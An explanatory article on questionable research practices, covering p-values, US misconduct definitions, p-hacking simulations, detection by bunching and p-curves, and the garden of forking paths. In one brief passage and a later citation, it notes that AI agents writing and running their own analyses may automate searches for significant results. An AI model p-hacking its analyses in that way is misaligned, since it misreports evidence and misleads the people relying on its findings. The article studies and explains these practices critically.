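# Questionable Research Practices: Between Honest Error and Fraud

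## Honest error, questionable practice and fraud

Questionable research practices are ways of doing or reporting research that make results misleading but fall short of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. For example, a psychologist might measure two outcomes and report only the one that worked, or an economist might try a dozen statistical models and publish only the best-looking result. In both cases the data are real and the arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is more likely to be wrong than readers can tell from the paper.

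Questionable research practices fall between honest error, the ordinary mistakes that every researcher makes, and research misconduct, which most people call fraud. How badly a practice misleads the reader is a separate question from what the researcher knew or intended, but people tend to treat an answer to one as an answer to both.

### How a significance test works

Many questionable practices exploit the significance test. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a memory course helps schoolchildren. She recruits 40 pupils, sorts them into 20 pairs of similar ability, and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which pupil takes the course. Afterwards all the pupils take a memory test. There are no ties, and the pupil who took the course scores higher in 15 of the 20 pairs.

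The test assumes that the course has no effect. The pupil in each pair who took it is then as likely to come out behind as ahead, so the 20 pairs behave like 20 tosses of a fair coin. Twenty tosses can fall in 1,048,576 equally likely ways. Heads comes up 15 times or more in 21,700 of them, and 5 times or fewer, which is equally lopsided, in another 21,700. Together, these make up 0.041 of the total. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect and the researcher had fixed the analysis in advance.

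Researchers in many fields call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, a threshold that is only a convention. Fifteen pairs out of 20 meets it, but 14 would give a p-value of 0.115 and fall short.

A false positive is a statistically significant result where no real effect exists. If the course is useless, this study still has a 4.1% chance of producing one. The figure isn't exactly 5% because pairs come in whole numbers. The opposite risk is missing a real effect. Statistical power is the probability of getting a significant result when the effect is real. If the course's pupils would win 70% of pairs in the long run, the chance of seeing 15 or more wins in 20 is only about 42%, so the study would miss this fairly large effect more often than it found it. With 50 pairs, the power rises to about 78%.

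The chance that the course is useless depends on how many courses of this kind work, so a p-value of 0.041 does not mean that chance is 4.1%. Suppose 100 such courses are each tested on 20 pairs, and 10 work as well as the one above while 90 are useless. About 4 of the 10 good courses will give a significant result, and so will about 4 of the 90 useless ones. Roughly half the significant findings will then be false, even if every researcher behaves perfectly.

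All of these figures hold only if the researcher fixed the analysis in advance. The 4.1% is the error rate of one test chosen before the results came in, so it doesn't describe her procedure if she had other tests in reserve.

### One dataset, three papers

In another version of this example, the pupils who took the course did better in 13 pairs instead of 15, which gives an unremarkable p-value of 0.26. The pupils also sat a reading test, and the course pupils did better on it in 15 pairs. These results could lead to a paper reporting "p = 0.04" in at least three ways.

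The researcher might make an honest error while entering the data. She swaps the pupils in two of the pairs that went against the course, so the count on the memory test rises from 13 to 15, and she publishes without noticing the mistake.

Or she enters everything correctly, sees that the memory test has failed, and writes a paper about reading that never mentions memory. Every number in the paper is true, but she had two chances at a significant result. If the two tests are unrelated, a useless course would pass at least one of them about 8% of the time, twice the rate the paper leads readers to assume. This is a questionable research practice and a small case of p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting one because it is significant.

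Or she fabricates data, adding ten pairs of pupils who don't exist and recording a win for the course in eight of them. That makes 21 wins in 30 and a p-value of 0.043.

A reader who has only the paper cannot tell which of these happened. The harm a paper does also isn't proportional to how much people blame the researcher. Most people would think far worse of the researcher who invented pupils than of the others, but the typing slip misleads people about the memory course about as badly as the invented pupils do, since both turn a null result into a positive one. The paper on reading may well mislead less than either, because the course might help with reading.

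### What counts as misconduct

In the United States, regulations define research misconduct. For research funded by the Public Health Service, including work supported by the National Institutes of Health, the current regulation is the Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024). It defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism at any stage from proposing a study to reporting its results. Fabrication means inventing data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification means tampering with materials, equipment or processes, or "changing or omitting data or results", so that the research record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism means using someone else's ideas, processes, results or words without appropriate credit. The definition excludes honest error and differences of opinion.

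A finding of misconduct requires that the conduct depart significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community and that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The institution or the department must prove the allegation by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely true than not.

The Department of Health and Human Services defines each of the three states of mind:

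- To act intentionally is to act "with the aim of carrying out the act".
- To act knowingly is to act "with awareness of the act".
- To act recklessly is to propose, perform, review or report research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism".

None of these mentions deceiving anyone, which many people would take to be the heart of fraud.

The rule took effect on 1 January 2025, but institutions had a year to prepare. They must follow it for allegations they receive on or after 1 January 2026, regardless of when the research was done. Earlier allegations stay under the 2005 version unless the institution and the accused researcher both choose the new one in writing.

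The rule does not define honest error. The department proposed a definition but dropped it after most of the people who commented on it called it unnecessary. The department's Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases, later issued nonbinding guidance in *Honest Error* (2025). Readers can largely infer the term's meaning from the definition of recklessness, which implies that an honest error is a mistake made without intent to mislead and without indifference to a known risk.

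The Office of Research Integrity's *State of Mind Guidance* (2026) says that a departure from accepted practice does not by itself establish recklessness. Neither does a lack of care, unless the researcher knew there was a risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in the circumstances. So the researcher who swapped two pairs of pupils has not committed misconduct, even if she is habitually careless with spreadsheets. But if an assistant had warned her that some of the groups looked reversed, and she had ignored the warning and submitted the same spreadsheet and p-value, she might have a misconduct case to answer because she knew of the risk.

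The unreported memory test is harder to classify than its reputation as a lesser offence suggests. Falsification includes omitting results, and she omitted one. An investigator could argue that the paper misrepresents the study. She would probably reply that the paper contains no false claims about reading, that the memory scores are still in her files, and that plenty of her colleagues do the same. The last point has some legal weight, because a finding of misconduct requires a significant departure from accepted practices. But the rule ties those practices to "commonly accepted professional codes or norms", and a norm that everyone endorses and many people break could support either side.

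### The category in between

The distinction between questionable practice and misconduct goes back to 1992, when a 22-member panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Responsible Science*. In the two years to March 1991, government offices had recorded more than 200 allegations of misconduct in science, about 30 of which led to confirmed findings. The two main federal agencies concerned, the Public Health Service and the National Science Foundation, then ended their definitions of misconduct with a catch-all for "other serious deviations" from accepted practice. The panel unanimously rejected the catch-all. It was particularly worried that someone could bring a complaint against a scientist just for using novel or unorthodox methods.

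Without the catch-all, much bad behaviour no longer counted as misconduct, and the panel gave it a separate category. Questionable research practices were actions that "violate traditional values of the research enterprise" and might harm the research process. The panel gave seven examples. Six were failing to keep data for a reasonable time, keeping poor records, giving undeserved authorship, refusing colleagues access to materials, supervising juniors badly or exploiting them, and presenting speculation as fact. The seventh, using inappropriate methods "to enhance the significance of research findings", is the only one about statistics and now gets most of the attention.

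The panel wanted universities and scientists, not the government, to deal with these practices. It saw no broad agreement on how serious they were or on standards. It argued that peer reviewers and colleagues best understand a field's methods and can discourage bad habits through appointments, evaluations and teaching. Official definitions of correct analysis might encourage orthodoxy and deter people from trying anything new. Institutions would decide which practices to penalize and would handle them separately from misconduct. Federal agencies would only support education and peer review.

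The National Academies panel kept these practices out of the misconduct category on the ground that they "do not directly damage the integrity of the research process", but in the same passage it acknowledged that they can "affect scientific conclusions". It is hard to see what would damage research more directly than wrong conclusions. The panel was also less sure of its boundary than its categories suggest. In *COSEPUP on Responsible Science*, a review of the panel's report, the cell biologist Frederick Grinnell (1995) repeated a colleague's summary of the report's purpose as "to separate the crooks from the jerks". But he also quoted the panel's concession, in its first chapter, that where researchers use data selectively, the line "between fabrication and creative insight may not be obvious". The panel's definition of falsification covered only changing data or results. The current federal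 definition also covers omitting them, which is what makes the unreported memory test so awkward.

In *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017), a later National Academies committee proposed the term "detrimental research practices" instead. It thought the original label was too gentle because some of these practices were "not questionable at all" and plainly violated the basic tenets of research. It also thought they might do more harm than misconduct. The committee widened the category from individuals to organisations, to include journals with abusive publication practices and universities with no capacity to investigate allegations. The category also covers "misleading statistical analysis that falls short of falsification", a phrase that doesn't specify where falsification begins.

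Some institutions define misconduct more broadly. In a 2015 analysis cited by the National Academies committee, Resnik and colleagues found that more than half of 189 US universities had misconduct policies broader than the federal one, most often because they had kept a clause on other serious deviations. In Britain, the research councils' 2013 policy classed suppressing relevant findings as misrepresentation, a form of unacceptable conduct. A researcher who buried her memory test there could have violated that policy. Broad definitions also carry risks. In 2003, Denmark's committees on scientific dishonesty ruled against Bjørn Lomborg over his book *The Skeptical Environmentalist*. The science ministry overturned the ruling, partly because the definition of dishonesty was too broad, and Denmark later narrowed it.

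Psychologists, at least, still use the term "questionable" despite an attempt to replace it. The fullest catalogue of these practices is *Bestiary of Questionable Research Practices in Psychology* (Nagy, Hergert and colleagues, 2025). The project started with 37 collaborators at a 2022 conference on improving psychological science, and 19 of them completed it. They worked in small groups and revised each entry until everyone agreed. The *Bestiary* defines questionable research practices as ways of handling data, at any stage from collection to interpretation, that will probably mislead people, "typically in the interest of the researcher". The definition normally excludes random error and practices that a field already prohibits, such as fraud.

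The inventory has 40 entries, sorted by the stage of research at which they occur.

| Stage | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 | Basing a power calculation on figures that don't suit the study |
| Data collection | 4 | Testing as the data arrive and stopping once the result is significant |
| Data processing | 7 | Recoding age as "young" and "old" after age in years shows no association |
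| Data analysis | 5 | Picking the random-number seed that gives a favourable result |
| Write-up | 14 | Reporting only some of the outcomes |
| Publication | 5 | Publishing only some of the studies |

The inventory lists each practice's likely harms, ways to prevent it, and clues that might reveal it to a careful reader. Nagy and colleagues also grouped related practices under familiar names, including 13 under p-hacking. They considered and rejected an argument by Wigboldus and Dotsch (2016) that no method of analysis is questionable in itself, only the failure to report it. That argument fits the memory course well, since a paper that gave both results would have let readers judge for themselves. It fits a loaded survey question less well, because the question stays biased even if the researcher reports it openly.

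The group discussed intention several times and finally removed it from the definition, reasoning that people can fall into these practices through ignorance or social pressure as well as deliberately. It placed the practices on a continuum between random error and fraud, excluding both ends. Leaving out intention suits a catalogue of behaviour, because readers can often see what a researcher did but rarely why.

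The list is a consensus among volunteers, nearly all of them psychologists and many with a research interest in how science goes wrong, and it covers only quantitative work. Other fields would write a different list. Nagy and colleagues cite focus groups in which Ravn and Sørensen (2021) asked 105 researchers, from the humanities to the natural sciences, which practices they considered questionable. The groups named 40 practices, of which only one came up repeatedly in all five broad disciplines and 19 came up in only one discipline.

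## P-hacking: repeating the analysis until a result passes

The researcher who tested both memory and reading but reported only reading was p-hacking with just two specifications. A specification is one complete set of analytical choices: the outcome, the sample, the control variables, the model and the test. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, trace the idea of p-hacking to the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who described it in 1956, though the name dates from the early 2010s.

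Methodologists use the term researcher degrees of freedom for the choices in collecting and analysing data that the research question leaves open. "Does the course help?" leaves plenty open, and a researcher whose first analysis fails has several ways to go on:

- She can measure several outcomes, such as memory, reading and arithmetic, and report the one that improved.
- She can test the data as they come in and stop recruiting once the result is significant, which is known as optional stopping.
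- She can drop one of the experimental conditions, or exclude outliers, meaning scores that look too extreme to be genuine.
- She can add control variables, such as age or parents' education, which adjust the comparison for differences between the groups.
- She can look for an effect in a subgroup, such as girls or weak readers.

Each involves running more than one test, although a single test can also mislead if the researcher chose it after seeing the data.

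Many of these choices have no single right answer. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, looked at how roughly 30 articles in one journal handled outliers in reaction times. Some researchers discarded responses faster than 100 milliseconds, others those faster than 300, and the cut-offs for slow responses ranged from 1,000 to 5,000. None of these cut-offs is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can defend whichever one brings the p-value below 0.05.

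### The arithmetic

When there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If a researcher runs k independent tests, the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 1 − 0.95^k. That is 10% for two tests, 23% for five, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. From the fourteenth test onwards, a false positive is more likely than not. (The two tests of the memory course gave 8% instead of 10% because each had a 4.1% error rate, not 5%.)

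Tests on the same people are rarely independent. Pupils who do well in reading tend to do well in memory too, so if chance has not produced a false positive for the course on one test, it probably hasn't on the other. The formula therefore gives an upper limit, because correlation lowers the overall false-positive rate by making each new test partly repeat the last. If two outcomes were perfectly correlated, the second test would add nothing and the rate would stay at 5%. Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, calculated that ten outcomes with a weak correlation of 0.2 give a rate of 34%, compared with 40% for ten unrelated ones.

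A researcher who admits to running 20 tests can correct for them, most simply by dividing the 0.05 threshold by 20 and requiring a p-value below 0.0025. Simmons and colleagues doubted that this could solve p-hacking, because nobody can say exactly how many options a researcher had, and the choice of correction would itself be one more option.

There is also a dispute about what the 64% describes. Suppose a researcher tests 20 different hypotheses and reports only the thirteenth, because it is significant. On one view, her procedure includes all 20 tests, so its error rate is as high as 64%. Rubin (2026) argues in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* that the error rate is 5%, because her paper makes a claim about the thirteenth hypothesis alone and only one test could have wrongly supported it. On this view, the 64% would apply to the claim that at least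 one of the 20 effects is real, which her paper never makes. Rubin accepts that hiding the other results may still bias the conclusions people draw. This concession matters more than the dispute for readers of a whole literature, because if researchers publish only the tests that pass, every published finding about a useless treatment is a false positive, whichever error rate one assigns to the test.

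### The 2011 demonstration

Simmons and colleagues used simulations to measure how much a few common questionable practices increase the rate of false positives. They drew random numbers for two groups of 20 imaginary participants from the same distribution, so no real effect existed, and then analysed the numbers in several ways, as a flexible researcher might. They did this for 15,000 samples and counted how often at least one analysis was significant.

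| Liberty taken | False positives at p < 0.05 | False positives at p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Test two outcomes (correlated at 0.5) and their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| B. Add 10 participants per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| C. Control for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| D. Run three conditions and report any two, or the trend across all three | 12.6% | 2.8% |
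| A and B | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

No single choice raises the false-positive rate above 13%, but together they raise it to 61% because the options multiply. Three versions of the outcome, two sample sizes, three ways of handling gender and four comparisons of conditions make 72 possible analyses. If all 72 were independent, the rate would be over 97%, but it is lower because they share most of their data.

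Many of the authors' colleagues believed that optional stopping was harmless. In a further simulation, a researcher started with 10 participants per group, tested after every additional participant per group, and gave up at 50. She found a significant effect 22% of the time, or 16% if she started with 20 per group. The p-value rises and falls as data accumulate, so a researcher who stops when it falls below 0.05 turns a temporary dip into her final result. With unlimited time and money, she would be certain to get a significant result eventually.

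The paper is best known for an experiment with real people. In the short version, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or "Kalimba", an instrumental that came with Windows 7. They then gave their dates of birth and their fathers' ages. After adjustment for father's age, the students who heard the Beatles song had an average age of 20.1 years, compared with 21.5 for those who heard "Kalimba" (p = 0.040). Everything in this account is true, but the apparent effect is impossible because a song cannot change when someone was born.

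Simmons and colleagues then published the full version. They had tested 34 students, some of whom heard a third song, "Hot Potato" by the Wiggles. They had checked the results after every ten or so participants, with no plan for when to stop. They had also asked many other questions, including ones about political orientation, mothers' ages, early-bird specials at restaurants and the square root of 100. Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference shrank to 0.9 years and the p-value rose to 0.33. In an earlier study, they had found that a children's song made people feel older, so they had also asked these students how old they felt. The Beatles group felt slightly older, but the difference was not significant.

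As a remedy, they proposed that journals require disclosure. Researchers would decide when to stop collecting data before they began, and report that rule. They would list every variable and condition, and report the results with any excluded data put back and any control variables taken out. They would also collect at least 20 observations per group or justify collecting fewer. The authors later regretted that last rule, according to *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), a post on Replication Index, a blog about replication in psychology. They decided that researchers should instead base sample sizes on a calculation of statistical power.

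### A dozen strategies compared

Simmons and colleagues simulated only four p-hacking strategies. Stefan and Schönbrodt collected 12 from the literature and simulated them in studies of various sizes, where there was again no real effect to find. Testing ten unrelated outcomes produced false positives about 40% of the time. Trying twelve ways of removing outliers raised the rate to almost 30%, and trying logarithms, reciprocals or square roots of the data raised it above 25%. Splitting the sample once into two subgroups gave a rate of slightly more than 10%, and switching between different tests of the same comparison gave only 7.5%.

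Stefan and Schönbrodt conclude that a single p-hacking strategy, pursued with reasonable effort, can typically raise the false-positive rate to at least 30%, though the rate stayed at around 10% or below for three of the twelve strategies they studied. They used their own judgement of what counted as reasonable effort and assumed that researchers would not automate the search, which may not hold for AI agents that write and run their own analyses.

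In simulations of researchers who moved from one strategy to the next, each new strategy added less to the false-positive rate. On its own, removing outliers would have raised the rate by 10 percentage points, but as the last step in a series it added only 3.5.

Larger samples give little protection against p-hacking. When no effect exists, 5% of tests come out significant whether the study has 30 participants or 3,000, so repeating the analysis is as likely to produce a false positive in a large dataset as in a small one. However, the spurious effect will be smaller in a large sample, and a reader who checks its size may see that it is trivial.

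### Looking for p-hacking in a literature

One of the 12 strategies is rounding a p-value down, for example from 0.054 to 0.05. Readers can detect this in a single paper by recalculating the p-value from the other statistics reported. Stefan and Schönbrodt cite work by Hartgerink and colleagues, who checked 2,470 p-values reported as exactly 0.05 and concluded that about two thirds had been wrongly rounded down. Most other forms of p-hacking show up only as patterns across many results.

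One such pattern is bunching. If researchers adjust their analyses until the p-value falls below 0.05 and then stop, a literature will contain too many results that barely pass and too few that barely fail. The caliper test counts the results in a narrow band on each side of the threshold. The threshold is only a convention, so the two counts should be about equal if it didn't influence which results were reported. But journals that reject statistically insignificant results can create the same imbalance without any p-hacking.

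Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, explain why bunching reveals only some p-hacking. In what they call slow p-hacking, researchers make small decisions, such as moving the cut-off for outliers, that each shift the p-value a little. This tends to leave p-values just below 0.05. Fast p-hacking changes the p-value a lot at each attempt, for instance by rerunning a whole experiment, and can produce a p-value anywhere below 0.05.

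The p-curve is the distribution of the significant p-values in a set of studies. If no effect exists and nobody has p-hacked, the curve is flat, because 1% of all p-values fall below 0.01, another 1% between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. If the effect is real, very small p-values become more common. With 80% power, about 74% of the significant p-values are below 0.01 and only 3% are between 0.04 and 0.05. A curve that rises towards 0.05 suggests that researchers repeated their analyses until a result was significant and then stopped.

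Stefan and Schönbrodt recount that Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, who devised the method, tried it on two groups of articles. The curve rose towards 0.05 for articles that reported results only with a control variable. It fell, as it should for real effects, for articles that reported results both with and without the control.

The method can fail if researchers run a batch of analyses and report the smallest p-value. This produces many very small p-values, so the curve can look like evidence of a real effect. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, in *Better P-Curves*, replied that researchers very rarely do this. *Detecting p-hacking* (2019) shows mathematically that searching across independent tests need not make the curve rise, so methods that test only for a rise will miss it. The paper derives other properties that a curve must have if there is no p-hacking, and tests based on them found p-hacking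 in data where the older methods had found none.

These methods reveal little about some literatures. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) reports little consistent bunching among estimates of how much schoolchildren fell behind, but at one standard setting only three estimates fell in the band around the threshold. The p-curve was also uninformative because some of the studies had millions of observations, and with that much data almost any difference is significant without p-hacking.

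Neither method can show that a particular paper is p-hacked, even when the evidence of p-hacking across its field is overwhelming. Both need many p-values, and a single p-value of 0.04 can easily occur without p-hacking. With 80% power, about one significant result in 30 falls between 0.04 and 0.05. With 36% power, which Ulrich and Miller cite as the median in a large survey of psychology, the share is nearly one in ten.

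### How much harm p-hacking does to replication

In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) used software to extract p-values from published papers and found signs of p-hacking throughout science. But its effect seemed weak compared with the real effects under study, and they thought it probably did not drastically alter the conclusions of meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies.

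Ulrich and Miller argue that p-hacking contributes fairly little to failed replications, in which a new study does not find a published effect. They reason that extra attempts also make a study more likely to detect a real effect. In their model, the base rate, which is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, matters most.

Call T the share of all original studies that find a real effect, and F the share that produce a false positive. If replications have 90% power and use the 5% threshold, the proportion that succeed is (0.90 × T + 0.05 × F) / (T + F). Suppose a single honest test has 40% power and a p-hacker can make several independent attempts. With two attempts, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 9.75%, but power also rises, from 40% to 64%. Putting such numbers into the formula gives these replication rates:

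| Attempts per study | 10% of hypotheses true | 50% of hypotheses true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 81% |
| 2 | 41% | 79% |
| 8 | 26% | 68% |
| Unlimited | 14% | 48% |

Two attempts barely change the replication rate. Eight lower it substantially where true effects are rare, but the difference between the base-rate columns is larger. Greater power in the original studies wouldn't close that gap. With a 10% base rate and one attempt, perfect power would raise the replication rate only from 45% to 64%. Ulrich and Miller cite estimates that the base rate is about 9% in social psychology and 20% in cognitive psychology. They add that if only some researchers p-hack, the overall effect shrinks in proportion.

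The journal *eLife* published its reviewers' objections alongside *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*. One reviewer thought the p-hacking in the model was too mild, since researchers who do not realise they are p-hacking can easily run dozens or hundreds of tests for each one they publish. Ulrich and Miller extended most of their calculations to eight attempts and replied that anyone who blames p-hacking for poor replicability needs evidence that it is massive. That demand is reasonable, but their own conclusion also depends on how many tests researchers run for each one they publish, which nobody knows. The bottom row of the table shows the result if the reviewer is right.

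The reviewers also pointed out that p-hacking exaggerates effects. A team that plans a replication around an exaggerated effect will recruit too few people, and might have 50% power while believing it has 90%. Ulrich and Miller reran their model with 50% power and found that p-hacking did slightly less harm. But they lowered the power of every replication equally, whereas the reviewers' objection was that p-hacking itself lowers power. The objection has limits too, because journals that select for significance tend to publish exaggerated effects even without p-hacking.

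Replication Index's *Who Holds Meta-Scientists accountable?* (2023), a fierce attack on a later article by the same two psychologists, also points out that false hypotheses gain more from p-hacking than true ones do. The numbers behind the table support this, since eight attempts multiply the false-positive rate by nearly seven but power by only about two and a half. The post also objects to counting the detection of a real effect as a success regardless of the effect's size. It cites a treatment for implicit bias that had a large effect in a sample of 30 people and an effect one tenth as big in a sample of 3,000.

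Ulrich and Miller say researchers should always avoid p-hacking. A high replication rate doesn't prove that research is good, because researchers can p-hack their replications too. Ulrich and Miller note that if each of five experiments has 36% power, the chance that all five succeed is only 0.6%, so a paper reporting five successes out of five should arouse suspicion.

Cai and colleagues show that p-hacking can even make the average published estimate more accurate. If journals publish almost nothing but significant results, the honest studies that get published are the ones that overestimated the effect by chance. Slow p-hacking adds studies that fell slightly short of significance, and their smaller estimates bring the average down. If journals would have published those studies anyway, slow p-hacking only inflates their estimates. Fast p-hacking always makes the bias worse. Cai and colleagues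 estimate that p-hacking may have removed as much as 54% of the bias from selective publication in research on behavioural nudges, but added 27% in research on development aid and economic growth. These figures cover the average size of published effects and do not account for the extra false positives.

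## Forking paths: one analysis, chosen after seeing the data

A p-hacker runs several analyses and reports one. Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher who runs only one analysis can have the same multiple-comparisons problem, if different data would have led her to a different analysis. The title comes from a Jorge Luis Borges story, and the paths are the analyses she would have run on the datasets she might have had.

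### The argument

The argument starts from the premise that a p-value is valid only if the researcher fixed the analysis in advance. The calculation covers imaginary repetitions of the study in which only chance is at work, and assumes she would run the same test in each. The 0.041 for the memory course would be wrong if she would have tested reading instead in some of those repetitions.

The other premise is that researchers settle many details after they have the data, such as whom to exclude, how to group people and which comparison to make. Gelman and Loken think that most do this in good faith. A researcher starts with a rough idea of the comparison she wants and refines it after seeing the data. Each choice feels like the only sensible one because she doesn't see the other possible datasets that would have led her to choose differently.

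If both premises hold, the p-value describes a procedure that the researcher did not follow. A researcher who fixes her analytical choices φ before seeing the data y computes the test statistic T(y; φ), and her p-value is valid. If the data influence her choices, she computes T(y; φ(y)), and the error rate depends on what she would have done with every other possible y. Gelman and Loken distinguish this from fishing, another word for p-hacking. Researchers who hear the criticism tend to think they are being accused of fishing, and reply that they ran only one test. That may be true, but it doesn't show that they chose the test beforehand.

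A single hypothesis can leave many choices of analysis open. Gelman and Loken imagine a researcher who expects Democrats to do better at maths problems about health care, and Republicans at problems about the military. She could explain a pattern found only among men by suggesting that men are more ideological, or one found only among women by suggesting that women are more sensitive to context. She must also decide how to divide a seven-point scale of party identification into Democrats and Republicans, and what to do with independents.

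### Two paths

Suppose a researcher studies a memory course by comparing people who took it with people who did not, using equal numbers of men and women. She looks at the averages first. If the difference between takers and non-takers is larger among the men, she runs a statistical test on the men's data; otherwise she runs it on the women's. Either way, she runs one test and reports it.

Suppose that the course is useless and that scores vary equally in both groups. The group with the larger difference then always has the smaller p-value. In 10,000 such studies, chance will make the men's difference significant in about 500 and the women's in about 500, with both significant in about 25. At least one is therefore significant in about 975 studies, and her rule gives her a significant result in all of them. Her false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. A researcher who tests both groups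 and reports only the better result gets false positives in the same studies.

| What the researcher does | Tests run | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decides in advance to test the men | 1 | 5% |
| Tosses a coin to choose the group | 1 | 5% |
| Tests the group with the larger difference | 1 | 9.75% |
| Tests both groups and reports the better result | 2 | 9.75% |

The error rate doesn't depend on the researcher's motive. A researcher hunting for significance has the same error rate as one who sincerely believes that the larger difference shows where the course works, if both follow the same rule. The coin toss shows that the error rate rises because the researcher uses the results to choose between the two options, not because there are two.

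Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) state the general condition in *Inference After Coding Agents*, which also proposes a correction for AI agents that analyse data. A test of a fixed analysis is valid if, when there is no effect, the probability of a p-value below any threshold α is at most α. That guarantee may not hold among only the datasets that lead the researcher to choose that analysis. In the example, a test of the men has a 5% false-positive rate across all studies, but the rate is 9.75% in the studies where the researcher chooses the men and 0.25% in those where she passes them over. Readers see the test of the men only in the studies where she chose them. As Gunsilius and colleagues point out, this can happen without a deliberate search for favourable results.

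Rubin (2017), in *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem*, describes a fork as an if-then rule, such as "if the scores are skewed, take logarithms". Three such forks make eight paths, for which he calculates a false-positive rate of 34%, or 1 − 0.95⁸. This worst case requires eight independent tests and data that always lead the researcher to the most favourable one. If she instead judges the skew from all the scores together, without looking at who took the course, her choice is unrelated to whether the course worked, and her false-positive rate stays close to 5%, as it does with the coin.

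Researchers also disagree about which repetitions should count, as they do over p-hacking. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) argues that forking paths don't affect the p-value if readers take it to refer to repetitions that always use the same test. In the example, readers would imagine a researcher who always tests the men, and the false-positive rate would be 5%. That rate is correct for the imagined researcher, but the real one reports the men only when their difference is larger.

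*Inferactive data analysis* (2017) proposes a different kind of conditioning that does deal with this, calculating the p-value only over datasets that would have led to the same selection. If the researcher chose the men and got p = 0.04, the corrected value is 1 − 0.96², or about 0.078. This lets her explore the data and still run a valid test, but she has to know what rule she used to choose the analysis, and few researchers could write theirs down.

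### Choices that seem to follow from theory

Gelman and Loken took most of their examples from studies published in leading psychology journals. In one, Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Their samples were 100 volunteers from the internet and 24 college students. They counted red and pink together, but a difference in either colour alone would also have fit their theory. They compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days.

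In the same journal and year, Durante and colleagues reported that ovulation made single women more likely to vote for Barack Obama and married women more likely to vote for Mitt Romney. They compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the other days. They found no overall effect, only a difference between single and married women, whereas Beall and Tracy reported an overall effect. The two teams had similar theories and designs, and each found a significant result in the comparison it chose.

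Tracy and Beall replied that they had set out to test a specific hypothesis from earlier research, and that days 6 to 14 were standard in their field. Gelman and Loken accepted that they had not searched through many analyses for a significant result. But they argued that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, so researchers can fix a theory in advance without fixing the test. If the women had worn a lot of red in the first days of the cycle, Tracy and Beall could have used the narrower comparison from Durante and colleagues and truthfully said that they were following the literature.

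A parapsychology experiment led to a similar exchange. Daryl Bem had asked 100 students to guess where a picture would appear on a screen. They were right 53.1% of the time for erotic pictures (p = 0.01) but did no better than chance for other pictures. Bem and two colleagues replied to critics that earlier experiments had led them to predict an effect for erotic pictures specifically. Gelman and Loken did not doubt this, but pointed out that a score significantly below 50% would also have fitted the theory, since arousal might interfere with precognition.

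The weakness of this case is that it depends on what researchers would have done with data they never had. Two teams might have chosen different days because each followed a fixed convention, and then both p-values would be sound. The differences between the papers show that other choices were available, but not that the researchers used the data to choose. Gelman and Loken answer that anyone who quotes a p-value has already made a claim about hypothetical data, so critics are entitled to ask about that claim. They also find it implausible that researchers settled every detail in advance without recording the plan anywhere.

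The evidence is direct in one of their examples, a study in which Petersen and colleagues reported that upper-body strength, measured by arm circumference, affects men's views on redistributing wealth. They found no overall association, but the link between bigger arms and opposition to redistribution was stronger among men of high socioeconomic status. According to the researchers' supplementary material, this result was not significant in the American sample when they used the questions from the Danish study. It became significant after they removed two questions that they judged unreliable in that sample. The removal may have been sensible, but a p-value calculated as if they had always planned to use the shorter questionnaire does not account for its effect on the result.

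### Bayesian inference and exploration

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each possible effect was beforehand, and updates it with the data. It does not involve imaginary repetitions, so it seems to escape the problem of forking paths. Rubin lists abandoning the usual error-rate framework as one solution.

Gelman and Loken are sympathetic to Bayesian methods but think these only partly solve the problem. They analyze Bem's result with a flat prior, which treats every hit rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and get a probability of over 99% that the students could do better than chance. But no earlier experiment had reliably produced such an effect, so a flat prior is far too generous. Even if we assume the hit rate that best fits Bem's data, his result is only a little over 20 times as probable as it would be by chance. A reader who gave precognition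 one chance in a thousand beforehand should therefore raise that probability to no more than about 2%.

Even with a good prior, the analysis must use all the data, including the comparisons that the researcher didn't highlight, or the selection will still bias its results. Gelman and Loken suggest multilevel models, which estimate many effects together and pull the noisy ones towards the average. Gelman (2014) noted in *In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper* that he was spending much of his time worrying about multiple comparisons, although in 2012 he and two colleagues had published a paper on why researchers usually don't have to. The two positions are consistent because the 2012 advice applied to researchers who model all the comparisons at once, whereas the psychologists had picked one. With few comparisons, however, a multilevel model's results can depend heavily on its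 assumptions.

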